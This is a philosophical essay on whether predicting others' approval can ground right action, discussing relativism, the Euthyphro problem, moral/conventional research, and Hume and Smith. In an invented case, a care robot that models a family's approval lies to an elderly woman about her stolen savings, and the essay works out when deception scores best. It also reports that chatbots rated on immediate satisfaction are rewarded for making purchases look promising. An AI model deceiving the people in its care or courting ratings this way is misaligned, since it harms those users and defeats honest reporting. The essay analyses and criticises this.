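# Can modelling social approval ground moral action?

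## What does it mean to act on others' approval?

People often decide what to do by predicting how others will react. A guest praises an overcooked dinner to please the host, and a teenager holds back a joke because a grandmother is at the table. Engineers now build machines that do something similar, such as robots that detect human reactions and chatbots that learn from human ratings. Philosophers have long asked how this way of choosing relates to morality. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith traced moral judgment to feelings of approval, and critics have replied ever since that an act can win everyone's approval without being right.

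### Approval, sanctions and norms

*Approval* is a favourable attitude towards an act or a person, and disapproval is an unfavourable one. People can hold either attitude without showing it. A woman may admire her neighbour's patience with a difficult father for years and never mention it. A *sanction* is an expression of approval or disapproval that rewards or punishes the person who receives it. Thanking someone is a sanction in this sense, although in ordinary speech the word suggests penalties. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval as a sanction. Punishments range from disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip and ostracism to physical violence (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,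 2020).

An agent can want the attitude without the sanction, or the other way round. For example, a flatterer who wants a pay rise doesn't need the boss's good opinion, as long as the money comes.

A *social norm* is a pattern of behaviour in a group that is maintained by shared expectations and sanctions. Examples include keeping promises and standing a certain distance from the person one is talking to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential analysis of the beliefs and preferences of someone who follows a norm. The follower believes that enough other people conform in situations of this kind, and that enough of them expect her to conform and perhaps will punish her if she does not. She prefers to conform only if she holds both beliefs. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore a habit rather than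 a social norm, because hardly anyone would stop if they learned that their neighbours had.

The belief about what others expect is already a small prediction of approval, and people can get it badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A landlord who turned a couple away to stay in good standing with the trade would have been bowing to a disapproval that was largely imaginary. (Unless, of course, the landlords were telling the interviewer what they thought an interviewer would like to hear.)

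Predicting disapproval does not always lead people to behave better. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving hunters among the Ik, a people of northern Uganda, who went out alone so that nobody would be there to expect a share of the meat. They avoided the people who would have held them to the norm of sharing, without challenging the norm itself. Anyone who foresees disapproval can likewise hide an act instead of changing it.

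### Acceptable, right, and to one's credit

*Social acceptability* is conformity to what a given group actually approves of or tolerates. Leibo and colleagues call it appropriateness and stress how much it depends on who is present. The same person, for example, behaves differently among friends, with family and at the office. So "is this acceptable?" is incomplete until someone names the group, and then a good survey could answer it.

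A survey of what people approve of would not obviously show what is right. Norms that discriminate against women and minorities have lasted for centuries in societies that found them acceptable. Some norms even persist after they stop being popular.

*Moral Worth and Skillful Action* (Horst, 2023) gives a workable definition of *rightness*: the right act in a situation is the one that the balance of morally relevant factors favours. If someone has promised to help a friend move house, and nothing weightier stands in the way, then helping is right. Philosophers dispute which factors count and how much each weighs, but the definition doesn't depend on how those disputes are settled. Even a person who thinks approval is the only factor that counts could accept it.

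Part of the trouble is that the word "morality" has both a descriptive and a normative sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the descriptive sense refers to a code of conduct that a group puts forward or an individual accepts, and the normative sense refers to a code that all rational people would put forward under certain conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes more simply between what is good or bad and what people judge to be good or bad. A practical way to tell which sense is meant is to check what accepting an account of morality commits someone to. An anthropologist can give a complete account of a clan's honour code, and believe that account, without feeling any pressure to fight a duel. But somebody who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense commits herself to regarding some conduct as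 immoral, possibly conduct that tempts her.

Rightness is easiest to equate with social acceptability in the case of table manners, which Thomas Hobbes called "small morals". It is hard to imagine all rational beings agreeing, under any conditions, on one correct way to pick one's teeth. Equating the two is harder for lying or theft. Some relativists hold that the codes of actual societies and individuals are the only moralities there are. That would bring acceptability and rightness very close together, but it is a substantive thesis that needs an argument beyond the meanings of "acceptable" and "right".

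*Moral worth*, a separate notion, is the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing, and it depends on why she did it. In Horst's example, a teacher promises to meet a student in the campus coffee shop at four, forgets, wanders in at four for a coffee, and finds the student waiting. The teacher has kept the promise by accident and deserves no moral credit for it. Philosophers disagree about what would earn the credit, and *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two main camps. One requires the agent to act because the act is right. The other requires her to act because of the features that make it right, such as the promise, whether or not she thinks of the act as right. An agent who keeps the promise because the student will think well of her does not obviously satisfy either requirement.

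### Approval as a procedure

An *approval model* is whatever an agent uses to predict how much a given audience would approve of an act. The *audience* is the people whose approval the agent is predicting, and they may be real or imagined. In a human being the model may be little more than a hunch built up from years of other people's faces. In a machine it may be a program that engineers have trained on thousands of ratings. Either way, an agent that relies on it alone goes through the same steps:

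1. List the acts that are possible.
2. For each act, predict the rating the audience would give it.
3. Take the act with the highest predicted rating.

In a formula: choose the act *a* that maximises expected approval *A*(*a*). The word "expected" is there because the agent seldom knows the rating for certain. *A*(*a*) is the average of the ratings the act might receive, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a risky joke has an even chance of earning 9 out of 10 or 1 out of 10. Its expected approval is 5, and a dull remark that is sure to earn 6 beats it. (This is also why the audience has to give numbers and cannot just rank the options. Whether the joke is worth the risk depends on how much worse a bad joke is than a dull remark.)

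The formula looks complete, but nobody can apply it without first making several choices that it does not mention.

An agent that acts on others' approval has to choose whose approval counts and, if several people's does, how to combine their ratings when they disagree. It also has to choose what the audience is assumed to know. It might predict how people would react as they are, with their mistakes and their interests, or how they would react if they knew the facts. Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who is informed and has no stake, is one famous way of settling both choices.

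Approval also depends on when it is given. A child at the dentist's may disapprove of an injection while getting it and approve of it ten years later. The audience may also be rating either the act or its results, and these can differ, as when a surgeon makes a sound decision but the patient dies. An agent that wants approval for its results has to predict what will happen in the world, whereas an agent that wants approval for its acts only has to predict what will look good to the people judging them. This second agent will pass over an excellent move if the audience cannot see its merits.

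These last choices matter in practice for chatbots that advise customers. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training such systems from human feedback, contrasts users' immediate satisfaction with their satisfaction after learning whether the purchase met their need. The same user can give the same advice opposite ratings at these two points. The paper argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for making a purchase look promising rather than for recommending a good one. It proposes simulating the outcome before collecting the rating.

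### Ana's savings

An invented case shows why these choices matter. Ana, an old woman with a poor memory, lives at home, where a robot looks after her. Her family has spent her savings. With the family in the room, she asks the robot whether her money is still in the bank. The robot knows that it is not. It can tell her the truth, change the subject to lunch, or lie and assure her that the money is all there.

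Here are made-up ratings, from 0 to 10, for three audiences. The outsider might be a social worker who knows all the facts and has nothing to gain.

| Audience | Tell | Deflect | Lie | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family in the room | 1 | 6 | 8 | Lie |
| Ana, once she knows | 8 | 4 | 0 | Tell |
| An informed outsider | 9 | 5 | 1 | Tell |

The robot has the same options and follows the same procedure in every row. It lies to Ana if it models the family's approval, and tells her the truth if it models the outsider's approval or the approval Ana will have once she knows.

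Combining audiences does not solve the problem. If the family and Ana get equal weight, telling averages 4.5, deflecting 5 and lying 4, so the robot deflects by talking about lunch, which is nobody's first choice. If instead there are three relatives in the room who each give the family's ratings, and every person counts once, telling averages 2.75, deflecting 5.5 and lying 6. The robot then lies again, and Ana is worse off only because more relatives are present.

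The timing of Ana's approval matters at least as much. When she asks, she does not know what has happened, and a reassuring lie would please her. Say she would rate the lie 9 at that moment, but 0 once she learned the truth. Telling her the truth would get an 8 either way. Now suppose the robot aims for the rating she would give at bedtime, and let *p* be the probability that she has found out by then. The lie's expected rating is 9 × (1 − *p*), which rises as she becomes less likely to discover the deception. It exceeds 8 whenever *p* is below one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Given Ana's poor memory and a family with every reason to keep quiet, *p* could easily be that low.

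The numbers are invented, but real audiences do differ about deception in care. The staff and managers in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* saw it as an advantage that robotic animals seem real, and they often went along with residents who took the robots for live pets. They focused on residents' wellbeing, whereas earlier writers on ethics had stressed deception and the loss of dignity. Older people, relatives and professional carers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* were less comfortable with giving a robot called Pepper the voice of a loved one. "That would deceive me, I don't want that," one older participant answered. The two studies concern different deceptions, so they do not show a disagreement over a single act, and neither deals with anything nearly as grave as missing savings. Still, they make it hard to believe that "people's approval"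 is a single figure a robot could look up.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) studies how people evaluate robots that deceive. One of its categories covers cues that intentionally misrepresent or omit details of the external world. By that definition, the robot in the middle column also deceives Ana when it talks about lunch to keep her from the facts. An outsider who hears that the robot "changed the subject" might well give it a 5, but probably would not if told that it "helped to conceal the loss of her savings". The ratings depend on how someone describes the act to the audience, and the formula leaves that description for somebody to decide too.

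### Three claims about approval

People who say that morality rests on approval may mean any of three things.

- The **constitutive claim** is that approval is what makes an act right.
- The **evidential claim** is that approval is a sign that an act is right, and a sign that can be mistaken.
- The **motivational claim** is that caring about approval is what moves an agent to act rightly.

The family gives lying an 8. If the constitutive claim is true and the family is the audience that counts, that 8 makes the lie right. Few people could accept that, so defenders of the claim choose their audience carefully. On the evidential claim, the 8 is weak evidence because it comes from the people who spent the money. The outsider's 9 for telling Ana deserves more trust. The motivational claim does not bear on whether the robot should lie. It would explain what moves someone to act, as when a daughter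 finally confesses because she cannot stand what her aunt would think of her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) similarly divides theories that tie morality to feeling. It separates four questions: why people make moral judgments, what the judgments consist in, what makes them true and how anyone can justify them. The sentimentalist answers to these questions are logically independent. The three claims about approval are also independent of one another, as a few imaginary towns will show.

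In a hypothetical town, long experience has taught people to approve of what really helps their neighbours. Their approval is evidence that an act is right, but it doesn't make the act right. Nor is approval their motive, since they do good out of affection and would do it even if no one were watching. Only the evidential claim is true in this town.

In another town, people do what is right only because they want others' approval, so the motivational claim is true there. But they get as much applause for driving out strangers as for feeding the poor. Since the townspeople approve of right and wrong acts alike, their approval doesn't indicate whether an act is right, let alone make it right.

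The constitutive claim can also be true on its own, but only if it concerns a different audience. Suppose that rightness consists in the approval of a perfectly informed and impartial judge. Actual crowds might still be so ignorant that their approval indicates nothing, and people who do right might do it from love or habit. For the same audience, however, the constitutive and evidential claims cannot both be true. Voters can be mistaken about who would govern best, but they cannot elect the wrong winner, because their votes determine who wins. Likewise, if the family's approval made it right to lie to Ana, the family could not be wrong about it.

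## Is an action right because people approve of it?

The constitutive claim is easy to criticise when the audience is Ana's family, a few relatives with something to hide. It is more plausible when the audience is a whole society that has lived by the same code for generations. *Moral relativism* is a family of views on which acts are right or wrong only relative to something, such as a society, a person's feelings or an agreement. The relativists Ruth Benedict, Edward Westermarck and Gilbert Harman all tied morality to the attitudes of actual people, though not to the same attitudes.

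### Habits, feelings and agreements

The American anthropologist Benedict gave the bluntest version of this view. In *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), Benedict argued that each society selects a small part of possible human behaviour and calls it normal, much as each language uses only a few of the sounds a mouth can make. Among the Shasta of California, a woman who fell into trances and seizures became a shaman with great authority, whereas Benedict's own society took such fits as signs of a dreaded disease. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people suspected their neighbours of poisoning them and of stealing their crops by magic. They laughed whenever they spoke of one kindly man who liked to help others, and thought him crazy.

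Benedict extended the point to ethics. She argued that each society has a morality of its own, and called the word "a convenient term for socially approved habits". She allowed that researchers might one day find a small part of right and wrong that all humans share.

Her examples show that societies approve of different things, but they don't show that being right is nothing more than being approved of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anthropologists use "morality" in its descriptive sense, and anyone who takes the word to refer only to the codes that societies actually have will deny that there is a universal morality. That denial follows from the definition, so fieldwork can't strengthen it.

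The Finnish philosopher and sociologist Westermarck gave a more developed theory in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). He held that moral disapproval is related to anger and moral approval to gratitude. The moral emotions differ from ordinary anger and gratitude in being disinterested and at least apparently impartial, so a person feels them whether or not she or her friends are involved. On his view, calling an act bad means saying that it tends to arouse moral disapproval, just as people call something "fearful" because they fear it. The speaker need not feel anything at the time. Most people apply labels they learned as children (he took her purse, that is theft, theft is wrong), but the labels originated with people who felt the emotion.

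Westermarck derived rightness from disapproval, defining a right act as one that it would be wrong to omit. He derived a different concept, goodness, from approval. People don't praise a neighbour for paying his debts, so on this account a man could do what is right all his life and never win approval for it. An agent that sought approval would therefore overlook most of its duties.

For Westermarck, a speaker who calls an act good speaks truly if she really tends to approve of it and falsely if she is a hypocrite. If she means that the act is good regardless of anyone's feelings, her claim is always false. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, classes him as a subjectivist rather than a cultural relativist because the relevant feelings are the speaker's, not her society's.

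Harman, an American philosopher, defended a third version in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He held that morality arises from an implicit agreement in which each person intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. On this view, an act can be wrong relative to one agreement but not another, just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua but not large for a dog.

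Harman limited his theory to what he called *inner judgments*, such as "she ought not to have done that" or "it was wrong of him to do it". It does not cover judgments that a person is evil or an institution unjust. He gave inner judgments the form Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), which means that, given motives *M* and considerations *C*, *D* is the act that agent *A* has the best reasons to do. The speaker, the agent and the listeners normally share these motives. If the agent lacks them, the judgment does not apply. Harman imagined a contented employee of a murder firm who was raised to despise everyone outside the "family". Telling him that he ought not to kill a bank manager would only make him laugh. We can call him a criminal and set the police on him, but in Harman's view it would be a misuse of language to say that it is wrong *of him* to kill the manager.

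Harman's evidence for a tacit agreement was that most people think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. They treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. He argued that tacit bargaining would produce this difference, because everyone gains from a rule against harm, while the rich and the strong would give more than they got back under a strict rule of mutual aid. The explanation is ingenious, but it also means that the content of morality depends partly on who had the power to hold out for better terms.

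Benedict, Westermarck and Harman would judge the kindly man on Dobu differently. For Benedict, he doesn't fit the habits his society approves of, and there is no further question about whether he did right. For Westermarck, a suspicious neighbour who calls his helpfulness bad and a visitor who calls it good may both be speaking truly. Harman would ask what the man himself intends. If he never accepted the local understanding that people keep to themselves, his neighbours cannot properly say that he ought to have followed it. Of the three, only Benedict comes close to claiming that a group's approval makes an act right.

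### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. In the secular version, the question is whether people approve of an act because it is right, or whether it is right because they approve of it.

Suppose some villagers pull a stranger's child out of a river and the whole village approves. The first answer is that the rescue was right regardless, and the village recognised this. Its approval may be good evidence that the rescue was right, but the constitutive claim is false. The second answer is that the approval made the rescue right. This seems backwards, because a villager who explains why she approves will talk about the child, not the other villagers. It also seems to imply that letting the child drown would have been right if the village had cheered it.

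Westermarck had an answer to part of this. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected that when an act first arouses someone's approval, we say that its goodness has just been noticed, not that it has just begun. Westermarck agreed. On his theory, goodness is a *tendency* to arouse approval, and an act can have that tendency before anyone approves of it, as sugar is soluble before it dissolves. The villagers can also still approve of the rescue because the child lived, while its goodness consists in the tendency of such acts to win approval.

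The cheering village is harder to deal with, and the reply depends on whose approval counts. Tilley distinguishes *agent relativism*, on which a moral statement is true if it fits the norms of the culture of the person acting, from *appraiser relativism*, on which it is true if it fits the norms of the speaker's culture. He finds both very implausible. An agent relativist has to accept that it is right to let the child drown in the cheering village. An appraiser relativist does not, because she judges the village by the norms of her own culture, which condemn letting the child drown.

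This reply is legitimate, but it helps her little. When the villagers apply their own norms and call the drowning right, they speak just as truly as she does, and nothing about the drowning makes her verdict better than theirs. So the second answer to Socrates is coherent, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks that what happens to the child settles whether the drowning is right.

### The reformer

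Suppose a woman campaigns against beating servants in a town where nearly everybody thinks that servants need beating.

1. An act is right if the agent's group approves of it and wrong if the group disapproves.
2. The town approves of the beatings and disapproves of the campaign.
3. So the beatings are right and the campaign is wrong.
4. But a reformer can be right before she has persuaded anybody.
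5. So premise 1 is false.

If premise 1 is true, every such reformer is wrong by definition until the majority agrees with her, even though the beatings hurt just as much before then.

Benedict herself asked for more tolerance towards people whose temperament their society has no use for, and she hoped that some society would one day examine its own norms critically. If morality is just the habits a society approves of, such criticism can't be moral criticism until the society has already accepted it. Benedict could answer that her plea rested on mental health, not morality, which is how she presented it. But then she was judging approved habits by a standard other than approval.

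Westermarck in effect gives up premise 1. He thought that moral feelings began as public feelings, but that some individuals later criticised their community on the basis of their own. In his view, denying that such people speak for morality would mean using the word far more narrowly than anyone does. He required only that their feelings be disinterested and apparently impartial. This allows the reformer to speak truly when she condemns beating servants, but a townsman with an equally disinterested enthusiasm for the practice also speaks truly when he calls it good.

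The philosopher G. E. Moore thought this absurd. If each of them is reporting only on their own feelings, they don't disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I came from Cambridge today" and the other says "I didn't". Westermarck replied with a comparison. One diner calls the food disagreeable, another says it isn't, and everybody would say that they have different opinions about it, even though each would admit to expressing only a feeling. The reply shows that we *call* such cases differences of opinion. However, diners usually stop arguing once they see that it is a matter of taste, and the reformer would not. (She and the townsman might also disagree about facts, such as whether beaten servants work harder. Westermarck gave knowledge a large influence on moral feeling, so he could count that part of the quarrel as an ordinary disagreement.)

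Harman's better reply is that what people believe to be right can differ from what their agreement implies. He describes a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but where other parts of their shared understanding, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. A reformer who exposes the myth is right by the society's own principles, even before anyone agrees with her. This probably describes many actual reformers, who often accuse their neighbours of betraying principles the neighbours already profess. But Harman's reply doesn't explain how a reformer could be right if her society has no such principle.

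### Approved slavery

Harman also considered a society of that kind. Nothing in its agreement counts against slavery, and its members would see no inconsistency in the practice even if they knew all the facts.

The objection from approved injustice has two premises, that some societies have approved of slavery and that slavery was not right in those societies. If both are true, a society's approval does not make an act right.

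A relativist may object that the second premise merely applies our norms to other people, and that slavery was "right for them". But that phrase could mean either that they thought slavery was right, which nobody disputes, or that slavery really was right when they practised it, which is the point at issue.

Harman replies that we can call the second society unjust and say that its slavery is bad and ought not to exist. But we cannot say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves, because they lacked the motives that such a judgment appeals to. He adds that such a society is unlikely, since treating people differently according to birth is arbitrary and people try to make their attitudes cohere. Harman escapes the objection only because he never claimed that approval makes slavery right. He leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others. Many people will still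 want to say that the owners acted wrongly, whether or not the owners could have been brought to care.

Approval in such a society may also reflect the interests of the powerful. Westermarck observed that powerful men may make a rule because it suits them. Once people forget whose interests it served, it becomes a custom, and even those it oppresses come to accept it. He cites a report that among the Rejangs of Sumatra a man without property or family did not consider his own life equal in value to a rich man's. If the weak approve because the strong have taught them to, their approval adds nothing to the case for slavery, even as evidence. Someone who wants to keep approval as the standard could ask what people would approve of if they were informed and impartial, as ideal observer theorists do, but the standard would then no longer be the approval of an actual group.

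### Belonging to several groups

A young man who belongs to a pacifist church is called up by the army of a country that honours its soldiers. If a group's approval makes an act right and its disapproval makes an act wrong, then fighting is right for him because his country approves and wrong because his church disapproves. The same act cannot be both, so either only one of the groups counts, and a defender of the theory has to say which, or approval does not determine what is right.

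Relativists can remove the contradiction by saying what the act is right relative to. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman compares moral frameworks with frames of reference in physics, where a person can be at rest relative to one frame and moving relative to another. In his earlier article, he noted that people already talk this way. Someone may say that *as a Christian* one ought to turn the other cheek, and then propose to hit back. A spy whose friend has found him out may say, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

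That works as logic, but the young man still has to decide whether to go. If he only pretends to be committed to one of the groups, Harman can set its demands aside, because only motives the agent really has matter. If he is sincerely committed to both, then on Harman's account of practical reasoning he must revise his intentions until they fit together better, changing as little as he can while satisfying his basic needs and desires. This is sensible advice, but it means his own reasoning settles the matter rather than either group's approval. Engineers who want a machine to do whatever is socially acceptable face the same problem whenever its users belong to more than one community.

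### The circle

The last objection concerns the word "approve". People also approve of songs and haircuts, so a definition of rightness based on approval has to specify *moral* approval, which creates a problem for the definition.

1. For an act to be right is for the group to approve of it morally.
2. To approve of an act morally is to judge that it is right.
3. So for an act to be right is for the group to judge that it is right.

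When the members of the group try to make this judgment, they have no basis for it. Each asks whether the act is right, which according to line 3 means asking whether the others judge it to be right, and the others are asking the same thing.

The way out is to deny the second premise, and both Westermarck and Harman can do so. For Westermarck, approval is an emotion that comes before the judgment, and he describes it without using the word "right": it is a kindly feeling towards someone as a cause of pleasure, and it is disinterested and apparently impartial. Harman's agreement consists of intentions, not of shared moral beliefs. Either answer breaks the circle. (Benedict doesn't explain what approval is, so it is hard to say whether she is caught in it.)

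Westermarck noted, however, that people may feel disgust or horror at an act that harms nobody, and be as ready to hurt the person who did it as if he had robbed someone. This disgust can be perfectly disinterested, so it can meet his conditions for moral disapproval. His account then has the awkward consequence that a harmless act is wrong when the people it disgusts call it wrong. Anyone who thinks these people are mistaken must be using a richer notion of moral disapproval, probably one that involves judging that the act deserves disapproval, which would make the account circular again.

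### What children say about rules

Most of these objections appeal to a conviction that some acts would be wrong even if everyone allowed them. Since the 1970s the American psychologist Elliott Turiel and his followers have studied how early in life people acquire something like it. Their method, the *moral/conventional task*, starts with a story about someone who breaks a rule, for instance by pulling another child's hair or by talking in class out of turn. The experimenter then asks:

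- whether the act was wrong, and how serious it was;
- whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it;
- whether it would be wrong in other places too;
- why it was wrong.

*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies in which children as young as three and a half judged moral and conventional rules differently. They said that pulling hair was serious, and that it was wrong everywhere and whatever the teacher said, because it harmed the victim. They said that talking out of turn was less serious, and that a teacher could make it acceptable. Researchers found much the same pattern in many countries.

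Some studies did not fit, because children gave the "moral" answers even about acts that hurt nobody. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States held that certain religious rules did not depend on authority, and children in traditional Arab villages in Israel took a similar view of calling a teacher by his first name. Kelly and colleagues asked whether people always give the moral answers when there *is* harm. They had noticed that almost all the harmful acts in earlier research came from the schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers.

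In one study, 1,635 adults recruited online each read two versions of a story and said after each whether the act was OK. In six sets of stories, an authority prohibited the act in one version but not in the other.

| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
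| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

So people don't always disregard authority when they judge harmful acts. But in four of the table's six rows, most participants rejected the act even when nobody had prohibited it, so the table does not show that people in general think permission makes harm acceptable. A prohibition also changes more than the authority's attitude. A teacher who spanks a boy against the law and her principal's orders is guilty of disobedience as well as of spanking. The participants were unpaid visitors to websites, and in most of the stories the order of the two versions made a significant difference, which Kelly and colleagues did not know how to interpret. Three of the researchers, Stich, Fessler and Kelly, later defended the study against published criticisms in *On the Morality of Harm*.

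More recent results are mixed. In *No Fair!*, a study of how children see fairness, most four-year-olds said that an act would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, whether it was a moral violation (70 per cent), an unfair distribution (68 per cent) or a breach of convention (64 per cent). The differences were not statistically reliable. But Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, measured the pupil size of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students as they watched someone destroy another person's artwork or play a game wrongly. Pupil responses to the two kinds of violation differed in every age group. Perhaps children react differently to harm before they can say what a teacher may and may not permit, although the two studies tested different children with different tasks. *Differentiating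 Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* found only partial support for a sharp line between moral and social norms. People tended to see norms about harm as the most internalised of the moral norms, and as among the least sensitive to concern for reputation.

Findings like these cannot settle whether approval makes acts right, because they are about what people think. Even if every child believed that hitting is wrong whatever anyone says, Westermarck would reply that they share an illusion, which he explained by causes such as upbringing and the authority of custom. And even if every adult thought that permission made whipping acceptable, a lone reformer might still be right to oppose it.

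The research does bear on what people mean by moral words. Benedict wrote that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" were historically synonymous. If they were synonyms in ordinary speech today, a child who said that hitting is wrong even where everybody does it would be as confused as one who said that a bachelor has a wife. It is more plausible that the two phrases differ in meaning. This argument is weaker against Westermarck, who held that speakers are often unaware of what their moral terms express.

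Even so, a teacher's permission is not a group's approval, and a child who insists that hitting would still be wrong may be thinking of what her mother would say. One of Kelly and colleagues' stories comes closer to testing the approval of a whole society. In it, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, and participants read that almost everyone at the time thought whipping was an appropriate punishment. Far more people accepted this than accepted the same whipping set in 2004. They may have thought that approval at the time made it right, or they may have meant only that the officer was not to blame for sharing the beliefs of his age, as *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests. The question they were asked, "Is it OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor?", does not distinguish between the two.

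## How did Hume and Smith build morality out of approval?

Benedict and Westermarck based morality on the approval people actually feel, including any ignorance or bias behind it. A group of philosophers in eighteenth-century Scotland had already taken a more careful approach, deriving morality from the approval an onlooker feels. Two of them, David Hume and Adam Smith, also explained how people correct such feelings before relying on them.

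Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow from 1730 to 1746 and had the young Smith as a pupil, based morality on approval before Hume and Smith did. According to D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie's introduction to the Glasgow edition of Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1976), Hutcheson rejected the view that morality comes from self-love, holding that people act well out of benevolence and judge one another without thinking of their own advantage. He also denied that these judgements come from reason. He thought people make them through a *moral sense*, a feeling of approval that resembles pleasure in something beautiful. Since this feeling favours wide benevolence over narrow, Hutcheson concluded that the best act brings "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers".

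Hutcheson's moral sense explains little, because he can only appeal to human nature to say why people have it or why it favours kindness rather than tidiness. Hume and Smith agreed with him that morality depends on feeling, but they wanted to explain approval by something simpler, which they both called sympathy.

### Hume's general point of view

Hume used *sympathy* to mean the passing of feelings of any kind from one person to another. He explained the process in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). An onlooker who sees a pale face and shaking hands has to infer the fear that caused them, because he cannot perceive it directly. He then forms an idea of that fear so vivid that he becomes afraid himself. An onlooker can also infer a feeling from its causes. Hume wrote that if he attended an operation, the sight of the instruments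 and of irons being heated would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

This explains how people can approve of something that brings them no benefit. A generous woman makes those around her happy. Someone who will never meet her imagines their happiness, feels a little of it himself, and so takes pleasure in her character. For Hume, that pleasure is approval, and a quality that pleases people when they contemplate it is a virtue.

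Hume held that an act matters to morality only as a sign of some lasting quality in the character of the person who does it. An approval model that rates acts one at a time, as the robot's did in the case of Ana's savings, measures something Hume thought secondary.

Justice needed a longer explanation, because a just act can do harm. A judge may have to take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, and an onlooker who sympathised only with those two would probably disapprove. Hume answered that people approve of the whole system of law, which benefits everybody, because they sympathise with society at large. The onlooker therefore has to understand a good deal about how the system works before his sympathy leads him to judge the act correctly.

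Hume then raised an objection to his own theory. People sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with their compatriots than with foreigners. But they approve of honesty as much in China as in England. If approval came from sympathy, it should weaken with distance as sympathy does.

He replied that people correct for their position by adopting "some steady and general points of view". Someone who takes this *general point of view* ignores his own connection with the person he is judging and sympathises instead with the people who deal with that person, whether or not he knows them. Hume compared this to eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful, because everyone knows how it would look close up. Similarly, a man may feel more love for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot,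 without saying that the servant deserves more praise, because he knows that he would admire Brutus more if he had known him equally well.

Hume made the correction for a practical reason. If people judged only from where they stood, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed. Hume gave an example from language in the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who calls somebody his enemy expresses a feeling that comes from his own situation and that nobody else has to share. If he calls the same person vicious, he expects his listeners to agree, so he must speak from a position that they can occupy too. Hume thought that concern for humanity could provide this position, since everybody has at least a little of it. Ambition could not, because what satisfies one man's ambition does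 nothing for anyone else's.

Suppose Ana's grandson has an uncle who bought him a car with her money. The grandson may feel only affection for his uncle. To judge the uncle from Hume's point of view, the grandson has to forget about the car and consider how such a man affects the people he deals with, including Ana. The grandson may then admit that his uncle is dishonest and remain just as fond of him.

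Hume expected this to happen. He conceded that feelings are sometimes too stubborn to correct, and that people then correct only what they say. When the grandson calls his uncle dishonest, he is reporting what he would feel from a position he does not occupy, rather than any disapproval he feels. Hume's concession therefore makes his theory rest partly on hypothetical approval, which a car is less likely to influence than ordinary approval, but which is also harder to observe.

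Another objection was that if approval came from sympathy, people would approve of a good character only when it actually benefited someone, and a good man in a dungeon benefits nobody. Hume answered that when a character is fit to do good, people imagine the good it would normally do. They likewise admire a well-designed house even if they know no one will ever live in it.

Actual approval still mattered to Hume in two ways. In the *Conclusion* he made a version of the motivational claim when he wrote that the love of fame makes people keep reviewing how their conduct looks to others, and that this habit keeps their sense of right and wrong alive. He also treated others' approval as evidence, adding that people rely on it to "prop our tottering judgment".

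### Smith's spectator

Smith took over Hutcheson's old post at Glasgow in 1752 and published the first edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759. His theory also depends on sympathy, but he used it differently. As Raphael and Macfie explain, Hume's onlooker shares the pleasure or pain of the people whom an act affects. Smith's onlooker, the *spectator*, can share any feeling at all, and he begins with the motives of the person who acts. He proceeds roughly as follows:

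1. He imagines being in the agent's situation.
2. He notices what he would feel there.
3. He compares this with what the agent seems to feel.
4. If the feelings match, he approves of the agent's motive, and of the act, as proper. If they don't match, he disapproves.

Suppose a man is screaming at a waiter over a bowl of cold soup. The spectator imagines getting cold soup, finds he would be only mildly annoyed, and disapproves of the screaming. When the spectator then learns that the waiter knowingly served nuts to the man's allergic daughter, he can sympathize with the man's anger.

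The spectator responds to the situation, so he can have feelings that the person in it lacks. Smith remarked that people blush for a rude man who sees nothing wrong with his own behaviour. In the same way, a spectator could resent the theft of Ana's savings on her behalf even though she knows nothing about it.

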